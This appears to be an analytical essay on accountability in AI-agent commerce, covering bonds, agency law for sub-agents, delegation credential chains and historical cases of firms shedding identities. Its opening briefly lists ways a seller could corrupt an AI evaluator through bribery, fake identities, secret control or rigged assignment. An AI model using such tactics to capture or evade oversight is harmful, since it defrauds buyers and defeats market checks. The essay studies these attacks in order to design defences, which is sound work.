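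In the Agent Commerce Protocol, the judge, called an evaluator, can be another agent. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, describes four ways a seller can attack this arrangement. The seller can bribe the judge, fill the pool of candidates with its own identities, secretly run the judge itself, or interfere with the assignment to get a dishonest judge chosen. Two of these attacks require false names, so the identity problem has moved from sellers to judges. This is still progress, because a market needs far fewer judges than sellers and can choose ones it knows. For machine 7, the data centre that houses it would be an obvious choice.

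*Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) takes this approach to purchases that a seller delivers later, with travel as the main example. It requires someone to be accountable for stating that an order was fulfilled, and its rules specify whom to trust, what their statement proves and for how long. The protocol also releases the hold on a buyer's money when the reserved item is no longer available.

Buyers can cheat as well. If B receives the bond whenever it reports a failure, B could use machine 7 all afternoon and then claim that it was busy. Destroying the bond instead would remove this temptation but leave an honest B with nothing. In the AgentValve payment system, a bad report destroys trust along the path between buyer and seller. The system limits the damage from false reports by making buyers pay first, so a dishonest buyer gains access to honest agents' trust only by paying honest sellers.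 Zhang and colleagues prove that if a payment path can have at most H links, each dollar paid in this way lets the buyer destroy at most H − 1 dollars of trust between honest agents.

Unlike a contradiction bond, a delivery bond also penalises honest failures. If machine 7 breaks down on one Friday in a hundred, an honest seller loses an average of $1.50 per sale in bonds, on top of the $1.50 it costs to lock up the money. Three dollars on a $100 sale is tolerable, but a seller with less reliable machines would have to raise its prices or leave.

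### What a bond can't secure

Suppose the seller promises both A and B that it supplies nobody else in their industry, using a different key for each. Each key has a $10,000 bond, which the seller loses if anyone proves that it supplied a competitor. Nobody can prove this without linking the two keys. If capital costs 5% a year, the second bond costs the seller $125 a quarter. If the false promise brings in $200 a quarter, the seller still makes $75 a quarter from it.

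A $16,000 bond would eliminate that profit, although the seller would never forfeit the bond. Keeping $16,000 locked up costs $200 a quarter, so the bond works like Margolin and Levine's recurring fee. Every honest seller would have to pay the same $200.

Promises about voting have a similar weakness. Suppose nine companies buy computing time together, and each promises to cast only one vote on which supplier to use. A company with two keys can post two bonds and vote twice. The company uses each key to vote only once, as promised, so neither bond is at risk. The bonds put a price on the extra vote but don't prevent it. According to research summarised by Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, when every vote costs something and there are two options, the best rule that gives nobody a reason to vote twice almost always picks the majority's choice if there are enough voters. Nine companies are probably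 too few for this to help.

Even when a breach is obvious, the seller may gain more from it than the bond is worth. If B needs machine 7 for a product launch, a rival might pay the seller $5,000 to leave B without it, and losing a $150 bond would not deter the seller. B cannot know about such an offer when it agrees to the bond's size. The harm to B may also far exceed the bond. *Quantifying Trust* gives the example of a coding agent with access to a company's live software, which could corrupt or disclose things that existed long before the job began. The possible loss is then very hard to limit in advance.

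Finally, bonds tie up money that honest sellers may not have. A company running forty copies of its agent, each with fifty open promises, would need 2,000 bonds of $150, or $300,000. At 5% interest, this would cost $15,000 a year. A large company can easily pay that, but a small one may not be able to borrow the $300,000. This is the problem Friedman and Resnick raised about rich and poor players. An underwriter could provide the money for a premium, but it would have to estimate how likely the seller is to cheat, and a seller with a new key might be the same one that cost it a lot of money last month under another key. Underwriters would therefore have good reason to ask who owns the key.

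*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes combining bonds with legal identity. An agent would place a bond in escrow before a high-stakes task and lose it if an independent AI overseer verified that it had acted maliciously or negligently. The money would go to the injured party or an insurance pool. Every agent, including those created by other agents, would also need its key linked to its owner's verified legal identity before it could enter the market. A victim could then collect the bond quickly and sue the owner for any remaining losses.

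## When is a sub-agent's promise the principal's promise?

A courier firm has one refrigerated van, with one slot free on Friday morning, from six to nine. Its main agent starts two sub-agents, one to answer enquiries from bakeries and one to answer those from florists. On Tuesday the first promises the slot to a bakery, A, and signs with key X. Ten minutes later the second promises it to a florist, B, and signs with key Y. Neither sub-agent can read the other's messages, and nobody at the firm has seen either promise.

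The firm has equivocated if both promises count as its own. Whether it knew about the conflict and whether it should be punished are separate questions. Courts had rules for all of these questions long before software, because two human clerks at one firm can also sell the same thing twice.

### Which promises bind the firm?

In American law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out the main rules, which courts often follow. An agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it to act as it does. It has apparent authority if a customer reasonably believes, because of something the principal did, that the agent may act for the principal.

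If a human clerk at the courier firm's booking desk has private instructions to sell only afternoon slots, the clerk has no actual authority to sell B a morning slot. The promise still binds the firm if B had no reason to suspect the limit, because the firm put the clerk at the desk. An agent with actual or apparent authority to appoint a subagent may do so, and the agent is then responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. If both sellers in the Friday case were human, both promises would almost certainly bind the firm, and it would have to compensate whichever customer it let down.

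It is less clear whether these rules apply to software. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue that they don't apply directly, because the legal relationship begins with mutual consent and software cannot consent. The law also deters human agents from exceeding their authority by holding them liable, and liability doesn't deter a program. Desai and Riedl therefore treat AI agents as tools and use agency law to identify harms that engineers should prevent. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues instead that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it.

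Courts have held companies responsible for their chatbots' statements without settling this argument. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada in 2024 to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars after the airline refused a discount its chatbot had promised a customer. The airline had denied liability for what the chatbot said, which the tribunal described as treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity". DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports a similar German decision, in which the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held a medical practice liable for its chatbot's misstatements to consumers and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. These cases concern false information, not conflicting promises, but they leave the courier firm little room to blame its sub-agents.

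The two views could lead to different results when a promise is absurd. Suppose the second sub-agent offers B free deliveries for life. If the sub-agent is a legal agent, the firm can reply that no reasonable customer would think the sub-agent had authority to offer that. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies this test to a chatbot that gave out a discount, asking what the business had led customers to believe. If the sub-agent is only a tool, it has no authority to exceed, so the firm would need another defence, such as that the offer was an obvious mistake.

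The same question arises for B if it buys through its own agent. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects the answer to depend on what authority the customer gave the agent and whether the customer set up the agent in a way that made it look authorised.

### What did the firm know?

The law often treats a principal as knowing facts that only its agent knew, which lawyers call imputation. In an opinion that the American Law Institute reproduces, a US appeals court quotes the rule that imputation applies if the fact is "material to the agent's duties to the principal". A booking clerk's duties include knowing which slots are taken, so a firm with human clerks would count as knowing about both promises.

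Courts impute an agent's knowledge to its principal, but they generally do not charge an agent with what only its principal knows (DeMott 2003, *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?*). The second clerk, who told B that the slot was free, made an honest mistake. The firm would be in more trouble if it had kept that clerk ignorant on purpose. A principal who withholds a fact, knowing that the agent will mislead a customer as a result, can be liable for fraud even though the agent is innocent.

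DeMott's main justification for charging a firm with facts that nobody told it is that principals would otherwise arrange not to hear bad news, then keep the deals that turned out well and disown the rest. The courier firm has a similar temptation. Suppose A agreed to pay $100 for the slot and B agreed to pay $140. If the sub-agents had shared a calendar, the firm would have sold the slot to A and earned $100. Because they didn't, it can serve B, refund A and earn $140. The firm therefore gains $40 if it owes A only a refund, but ends up $20 worse off if it must also pay the extra $60 that A spends on a last-minute courier.

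Two limits on imputation matter for AI agents. A principal is not charged with facts that its agent must keep confidential for someone else, so two courier firms that use the same booking service would not be charged with each other's confidential facts. A principal is also not charged with facts that its agent has forgotten, and a firm can make a sub-agent forget completely by erasing its context after every conversation. Some courts presume that an agent still remembers what it learned recently, and DeMott prefers this approach because forgetting can be so convenient. A log would further weaken the excuse of forgetting, since the firm could look up promises that its software no longer holds.

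If Desai and Riedl are right that AI agents are tools, there is presumably no agent whose knowledge a court could impute to the firm. The court would have to ask what the firm's staff knew and what its records contained. The result might be much the same, because the signed promises are records that the firm's systems produced.

### Who should pay for the mistake?

Blacklisting X and Y would achieve nothing, because the firm can replace both keys for free and the sub-agents have no money or career to lose, so any penalty has to fall on the firm. DeMott notes that agency law doesn't require a principal to be at fault, partly because this encourages principals to supervise their agents and set up good systems for passing on information. That is a strong argument for making the firm compensate the customer it lets down, regardless of what the firm knew.

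The argument is weaker for reputation. A reader who blacklists everyone behind a contradiction would treat this firm like the seller who deliberately sold machine 7 twice. What the firm does next is better evidence of its intentions. A firm that notices the clash on Tuesday, tells B and pays for another van has behaved quite differently from one that waits until Friday to see which customer is worth more. Repetition matters too. A firm can fix its calendar after an accidental double-booking, so one that still double-books after thirty complaints probably does it because it is profitable.

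### Following a signature back to the firm

This helps B only if B can find out which firm is behind key Y. The law encourages human agents to reveal their principals, because an agent who doesn't is personally liable on the contract. Desai and Riedl point out that engineers can be stricter with software and require it to show who its principal is and what it is authorized to do.

Today, agents often log in as their users. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends replacing this with a credential that names the user and the agent separately. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) sets out a fuller version based on OpenID Connect, a standard that lets people sign in to one service through an account at another. This version uses three signed documents, called tokens. The first identifies the user. The second identifies the agent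 and can describe its abilities and limits. The user signs the third, which contains references to the other two, such as their digital fingerprints, and can list what the agent may do. The third token should also state when the permission expires or how to check whether the user has cancelled it.

Designers can extend this to sub-agents by having each key sign a credential for the next. For the courier firm, it might work as follows.

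1. The firm's root key, R, signs a credential for the main agent's key, M. It allows M to sell deliveries worth up to $500 each until the end of December, and to appoint sub-agents.
2. M signs a credential for Y. It allows Y to sell Friday deliveries to florists for up to $200 each, until noon on Friday.
3. Y signs the promise to B and attaches both credentials.
4. B checks the three signatures, makes sure that neither credential has expired or been cancelled, and confirms that Y received no power that M lacked.

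Write P(k) for the set of things that key k may do. The last check is then

P(Y) ⊆ P(M) ⊆ P(R).

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of about 80 sources on standards, products and research, calls this rule scope attenuation. It prevents a sub-agent from gaining powers that the firm never gave its main agent. B can now tell that R is behind the promise, even if B has never seen Y before.

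Few firms could do all this today. Otsuka and colleagues concluded in April 2026 that existing systems handle a single step of delegation well, but that no deployed protocol could prove which person had authorised an action at the third or fourth step. One difficulty is that services describe permissions in different words, so software can't reliably tell whether "manage bookings" is narrower than "sell deliveries". Firms may also be unable to reconstruct the chain themselves. In an industry survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 24.4% of organisations reported full visibility into communication between their agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey from November 2026, describes several designs for credentials whose permissions narrow as agents pass them on.

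### What a log could check

Suppose every promise in the log comes with its full chain. Write ρ(k) for the root key at the top of key k's chain. A reader can then replace the test for matching keys with

flag = (c ⊥ c′) and (ρ(k) = ρ(k′)).

X and Y both lead to R, so the log now shows the conflict over Friday's slot. The chains also split at M, so the firm can see where it granted the same power twice.

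A reader can also check whether a promise was within the sub-agent's powers. If Y's credential covers only afternoons and B could read it, B can hardly claim it believed Y could sell a morning. Hiding the credential would not help the firm, because under the Restatement, a principal the customer didn't know existed cannot rely on secret instructions that gave its agent less authority than a customer would reasonably expect. An honest firm therefore has a legal reason to publish its chains.

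Cancellations belong in the log for a similar reason. Apparent authority can continue after a principal withdraws actual authority, and ends only when the customer can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has actual authority. A dated entry cancelling Y's powers would make it much easier to establish when Y's apparent authority ended.

B may also have a duty to check chains. South and colleagues discuss the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted. Under the Act, if two parties agree on a security procedure and one skips it, the other may be able to escape the consequences of an error the procedure would have caught. If B had agreed to check chains and did not, the firm might be able to withdraw from a promise Y made by mistake.

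However, narrowing powers at every step does not prevent double promises. M may sell the Friday slot, so it can give that power to both X and Y without breaking the rule:

P(X) ⊆ P(M) and P(Y) ⊆ P(M), but P(X) and P(Y) overlap.

A can check X's entire delegation chain, and B can check Y's, without either finding anything wrong. The same problem arises with limits on totals. If M may sell ten slots, it can authorise X and Y to sell ten each, and each credential looks valid even though together they allow twenty sales.

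*Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that deals with this before anyone makes a promise. It checks the agent against the organisation's own record of who may do what, reserves capacity under both individual and total limits, and then issues a single-use credential. If the courier firm set the capacity of Friday's slot at one, X's reservation would use it up and Y's request would fail. This would prevent the honest mistake without using the log. A dishonest firm could still let a sub-agent sign promises outside the system.

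### Withheld, cut and shared chains

If the firm shows B only the bare key Y, a reader has to treat Y as its own root and can't see the conflict with X. B can protect itself by refusing promises without a chain, just as it refuses promises that aren't in the log. A human agent who hid the principal would at least be personally liable to B, but B may not be able to find anyone behind a bare key.

Requiring authorisation chains catches careless firms more reliably than dishonest ones. The chain proves that R authorised Y, but not that R is the firm's only root key. A dishonest firm can create a second root key and build a separate chain under it, repeating the trick with K1 and K2 but using root keys.

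Chains can also lose their upper links as promises pass through several companies' systems. If the log stores only the last credential, from M to Y, a reader can still group promises by M, which is enough for the Friday case. Grouping by M would fail if the firm had one main agent for bakeries and another for florists, because the link to R would be missing.

In *Proof-of-Behavior Protocol for Autonomous AI Agents*, Dembowski (2026) proposes a log format that has this weakness. An agent's identity is its public key, and each key has its own chain of entries. Each running copy of an agent gets a new key unless the operator saves the old one. Every entry also names the principal, but only in text that the agent itself signs, and the format doesn't require the principal's signature. One firm could therefore appear under two spellings, and a cheat could enter a competitor's name to make it look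 guilty. When one agent passes work to another, an entry can refer to the other agent's entry, which could help a reader connect sub-agents, but the same kind of reference would also connect the courier firm to an outside contractor.

Shared credentials cause other problems. Otsuka and colleagues warn that hundreds of running copies of an agent can present the same credential at once, for example to inflate a vote. Outsiders also can't tell which copy signed a promise, and the copies can together exceed what a shared credential permits. If it allows one sale, each copy may see that it hasn't been used and make a sale.

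Giving each copy its own key and a credential from M avoids most of this. Readers can still use the log to trace all the copies to R. For firms that want that link to be visible, delegation chains therefore remove much of the conflict between good key security and a useful log.

### Which promises belong together?

A log that can trace keys to their owners still needs a rule for whose promises to compare. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the identity of a model, an agent set up in a particular way, a running copy, and the authority a person or organisation has delegated. They warn that confusing these leads to solutions that don't fit the problem. There are at least six possible levels at which to compare promises.

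| Promises grouped by | A contradiction it misses | Who it may wrongly accuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Key** | One copy changes its key between two promises | The owner of a stolen key |
| **Running copy** | Two copies of the same agent sell one slot | A broker whose software signs for several clients |
| **Agent** | The bakery and florist sub-agents sell one slot | The same broker |
| **Deploying firm** | Two subsidiaries promise what only one can deliver | A platform that runs agents for its customers |
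| **Corporate group** | Two firms with separate owners secretly work together | Sister companies that really do operate separately |
| **Model developer** | One firm uses models from two developers | The developer, for its customers' contradictions |

Grouping promises more widely, from the single running copy up to the corporate group, generally reveals more contradictions but also leads to more innocent parties being accused. Grouping by model developer doesn't fit this pattern. If the courier firm runs its bakery sub-agent on Claude and its florist sub-agent on GPT, grouping by developer misses the conflict that grouping by firm would catch.

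Treating a model's developer as the promiser also produces many false accusations. Suppose 1,000 unrelated courier firms use the same developer's model, and each tells a different local bakery that it carries for no other. Every firm keeps its word, but the log would count each pair of promises as a contradiction, for a total of 499,500, without a single real case of equivocation.

Developers may still have some responsibility. A model that readily sells the same slot twice has a fault, and researchers can find it by comparing the model's behaviour across many customers, much as Andon Labs counted broken truces. Courts may also look beyond the company using an AI system. PYMNTS reports that a US court allowed discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that a screening tool made by the software company Workday acted as an employer's agent. But those claims concern what the tool did to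 job applicants, so they don't justify blaming a developer for incompatible promises made by two of its customers.

Brokers need more care, because a broker's signature really is on both promises. Suppose a freight broker sells for two courier firms. It promises A, on behalf of the first, that the firm carries for no other bakery, and gives another bakery the same promise on behalf of the second. Both couriers can keep their word, so grouping by the broker's key would be wrong. (The broker may have a separate problem with its own clients, since the Restatement forbids an agent to assist its principal's competitors without the principal's consent.)

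A cheat could exploit any exception for brokers by claiming that an awkward promise belonged to some unnamed client. Requiring a credential signed by the client's root key can prevent this. If the broker has no such credential, a reader should treat the promise as the broker's own. Similarly, in law, a human agent becomes a party to the contract alongside the principal if the customer knows that there is a principal but not who it is. Some shared agents will hold credentials from several clients, so each promise must also name the client on whose behalf it is made.

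For most promises, the best default is to treat the deploying firm as the one making the promise, because it is usually the smallest unit that controls all its sub-agents and that a customer can sue. But some promises are meant to cover more than one company. If the courier firm tells A that "we carry for no other bakery", whether its sister company can carry for A's rival without breaking the promise depends on whether "we" includes the sister company. If the promise covered only the courier firm, a log should not flag a contradiction, even if the owners hid the connection between the two companies. A can avoid the ambiguity by asking for a promise that names the firm and every company under the same control. The log can then group that promise under all of those companies instead of the firm alone.

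## Can organisations shed their names too?

Tying every agent to a registered company would identify agents in a log better than keys do. A company has people who run it and usually a bank account, and a customer can sue it. But its owners can close it and open another, run several at once, or sell it to somebody else. Trucking regulators, tax authorities and browser makers have had to deal with this, with mixed success.

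### Trucking companies that change their names

In August 2008 a bus crashed in Sherman, Texas, and 17 passengers died. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) had ordered the bus operator to stop running two months earlier, but the operator had continued under a new identity. Such a business is called a chameleon carrier. *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains how easy the change was. Companies that carry goods or passengers between states must get a number from the Department of Transportation. FMCSA files each company's crashes, inspections and fines under its number, and a new number comes with an empty file. Before the Sherman crash, a banned company could apply again online with its old name, address and phone number, and FMCSA had no process for detecting this.

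In 2009 GAO identified 20 bus companies that had probably come back in this way, and some had made little effort to hide it. One, in California, operated from a shop that still had the banned company's brochures and business cards on the counter. The banned company had failed to pay a fine of about $5,000 for 11 safety violations.

For its 2012 report, GAO wanted a way to pick out likely chameleons from the paperwork alone. It compared about 326,000 companies that applied between 2005 and 2010 with every company registered since 1974, using details such as names, officers, addresses and phone numbers. It flagged an applicant if two conditions held:

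flag = (enough details match an earlier company) and (the earlier company had a motive to disappear)

A company's motive for taking a new identity could be a severe crash, a fine, an order to stop operating, a failing safety rating or a bankruptcy. GAO flagged a 2009 applicant that had the same name, officer and phone number as a company that had been in a crash and was then ordered to stop operating. It did not flag a 2008 applicant that matched an earlier company on six details, because the earlier company had no such history.

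The second condition serves the same purpose as a conflict over machine 7 does for two keys that seem to match. GAO tested its method by comparing how often old companies with and without a motive matched a new applicant. Those with a motive matched about twice as often. If innocent matches are equally common in both groups, roughly half of the flagged companies had an innocent explanation, such as a family reorganising its business after a death or divorce. This estimate is rough because a bankrupt company may have more innocent reasons to reorganise than a healthy one.

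GAO flagged 759 applicants in 2005 and 1,136 in 2010. Applications also grew, so the flagged share rose only from 1.5% to 1.7%.

| By the end of 2010 | Flagged applicants (5,640) | Other applicants (320,597) |
|---|---|---|
| **In a severe crash** | 18% | 6% |
| **Fined** | 6% | 2% |
| **Ordered to stop operating** | 7% | 11% |

Crashes involving flagged companies killed 217 people and injured 3,561. But the table probably exaggerates how much more dangerous these companies were. Thousands of applicants leave the industry soon after applying, so they have few or no trucks on the road that could crash. People who have run a trucking company before are presumably more likely to actually operate the next one. About 95% of the applicants that later had a severe crash were not flagged, so flagged companies were a small part of the problem.

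### Who has to prove the link?

After the Sherman crash, FMCSA began to vet every new bus company and, from 2009, every household mover. Staff compared each application with the records of poorly performing companies and looked at websites and state filings. Between August 2008 and May 2011 they handled 5,777 applications and rejected 1,408, some of them only because the applicant didn't answer questions. Another 527 applicants, more than one in six of the movers, switched to freight applications, which nobody vetted. Officials suspected that some had done so to avoid the check. If a log required proof of identity for one kind of promise but not for another, those making promises might likewise switch to the unchecked kind.

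Vetting required applicants to satisfy the agency before starting work. Once a company was operating, the agency had to prove that the company was the old one under a new name, through a legal process that could take months or even years.

Much of the difficulty came from the law of successor liability, which decides when a new company must answer for what an old one did. GAO found that the rules differed from state to state:

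- In Texas, a company that takes over another's business is not liable for its obligations unless it clearly accepts them. Officials found cases there hard to pursue unless the company confessed.
- In New York, the old company must have stopped before the new one started. A few weeks of overlap could ruin a case.
- In Florida, the same officers, directors and shareholders must be behind both companies, so an owner could put a spouse's name on the new one.

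In 2010 an FMCSA decision left it unclear whether state or federal law applied, so officials began gathering evidence for both. In the agency's southern region, cases that had taken three to six weeks then took six to twelve months. The first fine for evading the rules was $200 to $500, while applying for operating authority cost $300. The agency also couldn't simply limit each company to one number, because honest companies sometimes want separate numbers for separate lines of business.

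The New York rule would be especially bad for a log of promises. The seller of machine 7 can make the double promise because it uses K1 and K2 at the same time. If each key belonged to a different company, that overlap would also make it harder to treat the second company as the successor of the first.

### Ten years of screening

FMCSA adopted GAO's two conditions and, according to GAO, extended vetting to all new applicants in February 2016. This should have made the old trick much harder. Yet the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Launches New Anti-Fraud Registration System* (2026) describes a system in which an applicant needed only an email, a name and a physical address, and estimates that several thousand suspicious numbers were in circulation. A department launching a replacement has a reason to exaggerate the old system's faults. But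 the two accounts are compatible, because screening for reused details catches only operators who reuse them, and a new phone number and email address cost very little.

FreightWaves' *FMCSA Delivers on 30-Year Promise With Motus Registration System* reports about 55,000 new numbers in the first half of 2025 alone. Freight brokers needed a way to check whether a shut-down carrier had used an address or phone number, so DAT, a private company, built a free tool for this.

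The replacement, Motus, opened to all carriers in May 2026. It checks applicants' government identity documents, scans their faces and uses outside data to confirm that the business exists. Dills (2026) reports in *FMCSA's Motus* that existing companies also have to verify their identity to claim their profiles. This should stop people from registering under invented names. It is less clear whether it will stop a banned operator who has a relative register the company, because the scan establishes only who registered it.

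Congress is considering two further bills. The SAFE Act would order a new count of chameleon carriers and an automated tool to flag suspicious applications, according to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Kim Introduce SAFE Act to Crack Down on “Chameleon Carriers”* (2026). Agency staff would still make the final decisions, and wrongly flagged applicants could appeal. The REVOKE Act would let the transportation secretary inactivate certain numbers immediately, according to FleetOwner's *REVOKE Act targets chameleon carriers through tighter DOT registration rules* (2026).

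Finding the link helps little unless someone acts on it. Garner-Bunch (2026), in *DOT watchdog refers 20 motor carrier cases for prosecution in 6 months*, counts 20 referrals between April and September 2026, including cases of falsified inspection records as well as companies that came back. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell and Markey Call Out Critical Gaps in Fatal Accident Data*, two Democratic senators say that FMCSA's enforcement actions have fallen by 65% under the Trump administration.

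### Keeping the business and dropping the debts

The owners of a phoenix company mostly want to escape their debts, whereas a chameleon carrier wants to escape a bad record. They move the equipment, staff and customers of a failing company into a new one for little or no money, and leave the old company to be wound up with its taxes, wages and suppliers' bills unpaid.

In 2018 the accounting firm PwC estimated for the Australian Taxation Office and two other agencies that potential illegal phoenix activity had cost between A$2.85 billion and A$5.13 billion in the 2015–16 financial year. Unpaid taxes made up A$1.66 billion. Suppliers lost between A$1.16 billion and A$3.17 billion, and employees between A$31 million and A$298 million. The range is wide partly because an honest business that fails and starts again looks much like illegal phoenix activity from outside.

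Many of these companies are easy to link because the same people run both the old company and the new one. In *ASIC v Somerville* (2009), a solicitor had advised the directors of several struggling companies to transfer their assets to new companies in exchange for shares of little real value. An Australian court found that the directors had breached their duties and that the solicitor had been involved in the breaches. Recovering assets takes time. A liquidator, who winds up the failed company on behalf of its creditors, usually starts looking only after the assets have gone. The liquidator also needs money to sue, and a company that has just given away its assets rarely has any.

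In general, a new company doesn't owe an old company's debts merely because the same people own both, so Australian law targets the assets and the people. Since 2020, liquidators have had wider powers to recover property that a failing company gave away for much less than it was worth. Since late 2021, directors have also had to prove their identity and obtain a director ID, a number they keep for life and use for every company. An investigator can use it to find all of a director's companies, past and present, even if the director's name is spelled differently in different records.

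In Britain, section 216 of the Insolvency Act 1986 also bars a director of a company that went into insolvent liquidation from running a business under the same or a similar name for five years, unless a court gives permission or an exception applies. A director who breaks the rule commits a crime and can become personally liable for the new company's debts. The rule protects customers who might think they were still dealing with the old company, but it doesn't stop a chameleon carrier, which operates under a different name anyway.

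The phoenix company is the bigger problem of the two for a log of promises. Open promises are obligations, much like debts. If the seller of machine 7 moved the machine to a new company on Thursday, A and B would both hold valid promises from a company that had nothing left to deliver. The log would show who had promised what, but probably not a contradiction between the old company and the new one.

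### How much can a company lose?

Limited liability means that a company's owners can normally lose only what they have put into it. Let F be what a court awards against the company, V the money and property the company still has, and W what its name is worth to its owners in future business. If the company breaks a promise and the victim proves it, the owners lose at most

min(F, V) + W.

Suppose the seller keeps the machines in one company and signs contracts through another, which has $2,000 in the bank. The second company falsely promises A exclusivity, and the breach costs A $50,000. A can win the full amount in court but collect only $2,000. If the false promise earned the owners $5,000, which they have already paid out to themselves, they profit unless the contracting company's name is worth more than $3,000 to them.

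Courts can sometimes make a company's owners pay what it owes, typically where they used the company for fraud. But the victim has to sue and prove the case, which a buyer of a $100 slot won't do. Licences, bans on individual directors and criminal charges can work where damages don't, because they don't depend on what the company owns.

A company is still a much better name than a key, because setting one up costs money and takes some paperwork. If each new company cost $300, the price of an American trucking application in GAO's report, nobody would abandon one to sell a $100 slot twice, provided that the victim noticed. But the owner of a truck fleet facing an order to stop operating has far more than $300 at stake and will pay for a new company. Bonds also remain useful when everyone knows which company is behind a promise, because the victim can collect from a $10,000 deposit that the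 owners can't withdraw.

### Buying somebody else's good name

Owners can also sell a company with its record intact. The economist Steven Tadelis modelled this in *What's in a Name?*, a 1999 article on reputation as a tradable asset. In the model, some sellers are good at their work and others are not. Customers see the record attached to a name, but not who owns the name or when it is sold. Sellers who leave the market no longer need their names, so they sell them to newcomers.

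Tadelis showed that good sellers can't be the only buyers of good names, even though they are the ones who can keep them good. Suppose they were. Customers would then pay a high price to anyone with a clean record, even just after the name was sold, before the new owner had done any work. A bad seller could buy a name, charge the high price and do poor work until the record showed it. So in equilibrium some bad sellers buy good names too, and customers pay less for work from sellers with clean records as a result.

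The trade in names also has a benefit, which Tadelis developed in a later article. An owner who is about to retire has no future customers to lose and might cheat the remaining ones. But if the name will sell for a good price, the owner has a reason to protect its reputation until the sale.

Binding agents to companies makes this kind of sale easier. Someone who buys a private key can never be sure that the seller hasn't kept a copy. Buying a company avoids this problem, because the buyer gets its shares, contracts and place in the register, and can replace all its keys the next day. The log would show an old and reliable name rotating its keys, which is good security practice, and A couldn't tell from the entries that it was now dealing with a stranger.

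### WoSign and StartCom

Browser makers discovered such a sale in 2016. WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority (a company that issues websites' certificates), had a growing number of problems. *CA/WoSign Issues*, a list that Firefox's maker, Mozilla, published during its investigation, records, among other problems, that WoSign issued 1,132 certificates in early 2015 that used SHA-1, an ageing fingerprint method, and expired later than industry guidance recommended. WoSign (2016) confirmed the number but argued that some of the listed issues had not violated the rules.

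StartCom was an Israeli certificate authority that browsers trusted separately from WoSign. WoSign finished buying StartCom in November 2015 without telling Mozilla, whose rules required certificate authorities to disclose a change of ownership.

A report in Mozilla's public bug tracker gave one clue to the connection between StartCom and WoSign. It describes a setting in requests to StartCom's automated service. By default, the service returned a certificate signed by StartCom, but changing one digit produced one signed by WoSign. The test certificate also used SHA-1 and was dated 20 December 2015, months before anyone had requested it. The date mattered because authorities had to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates on 1 January 2016, and browsers planned to enforce the ban by checking the date that the authority itself had written.

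Gerv (Gervase Markham, who led Mozilla's investigation) also cited entries in Hong Kong and British company registers in a public message, and concluded that the purchase was "not in a grey area". He had given both companies 48 hours to comment and had received no answer on this point. Google (2016) reported that StartCom had replaced its infrastructure, staff, policies and issuing systems with WoSign's, and that the managers of both companies had tried to mislead browser makers about the relationship.

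The second name was useful because it had its own place in every browser, so a ban on WoSign alone would have left its owner with a working authority. Undisclosed ownership could also give a company an extra vote in the industry's rule-making forum, which allowed one vote per company, including its affiliates. Gerv compared the pair with Symantec, VeriSign and Thawte, three brands that shared one vote because one company controlled them.

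About ten months after the purchase, the link was public. In October 2016 Mozilla announced in *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* that Firefox would stop trusting new certificates from both companies, and Google did the same for Chrome. Firefox recognised the companies' main signing keys by their fingerprints, so they could not regain Firefox's trust by having another authority vouch for those keys. WoSign could apply again with new keys from June 2017, after fixing a list of problems. StartCom could return sooner if it convinced Mozilla's community that WoSign no longer controlled it. It never regained browsers' trust, and it stopped issuing certificates at the start of 2018.

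Browser makers had several advantages over the trucking regulator. They dealt with fairly few authorities instead of tens of thousands of applicants a year. Researchers could examine the certificates, and volunteers did much of the work in public. Above all, Mozilla decided which authorities its own browser trusted, so it didn't have to prove in court that the two companies were one. Once the evidence was strong, StartCom had to show that it was independent. A marketplace for AI agents could claim a similar right in its membership terms. It would also need to protect sellers it wrongly linked, since losing access to a large marketplace can ruin an honest company.

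### Can a buyer look up the owner?

A beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, however many other companies stand in between. If B could look up the beneficial owners of the companies behind K1 and K2, the double promise would be much harder to hide.

For a long time, people could buy companies without telling anyone who they were. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested this in *Global Shell Games* (2014). Posing as consultants, they sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in 182 countries that set up companies for customers, and asked for one that would keep its owner's identity confidential. International standards require such firms to identify their customers. Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for no identity documents, so a customer would need four or five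 replies on average to find a firm that asked for none. Firms in well-known tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

The researchers stopped before buying anything, so some firms might have asked for documents later. The emails are also well over a decade old, and several governments have since tightened their rules.

From January 2024, the United States required an estimated 32 million companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime agency. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States, leaving the requirement only for foreign companies registered to do business there. A cheat can therefore avoid reporting by forming an American company. Even the original rule would not have helped B directly, because only authorities and some banks could see the reports.

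Britain has moved in the other direction. Anyone can search the Companies House register for free, and it lists people who hold more than a quarter of a company's shares or votes or otherwise control it. For years nobody checked the entries, and people registered companies under absurd or stolen names. Since November 2025, new directors have had to verify their identity, and existing directors and major owners must do so during a one-year transition. B can now find out whether two British companies list the same verified person as owner. But four partners with exactly a quarter each would not have to be listed as owners based on their shares alone, and a verified person may still be standing in for somebody else.

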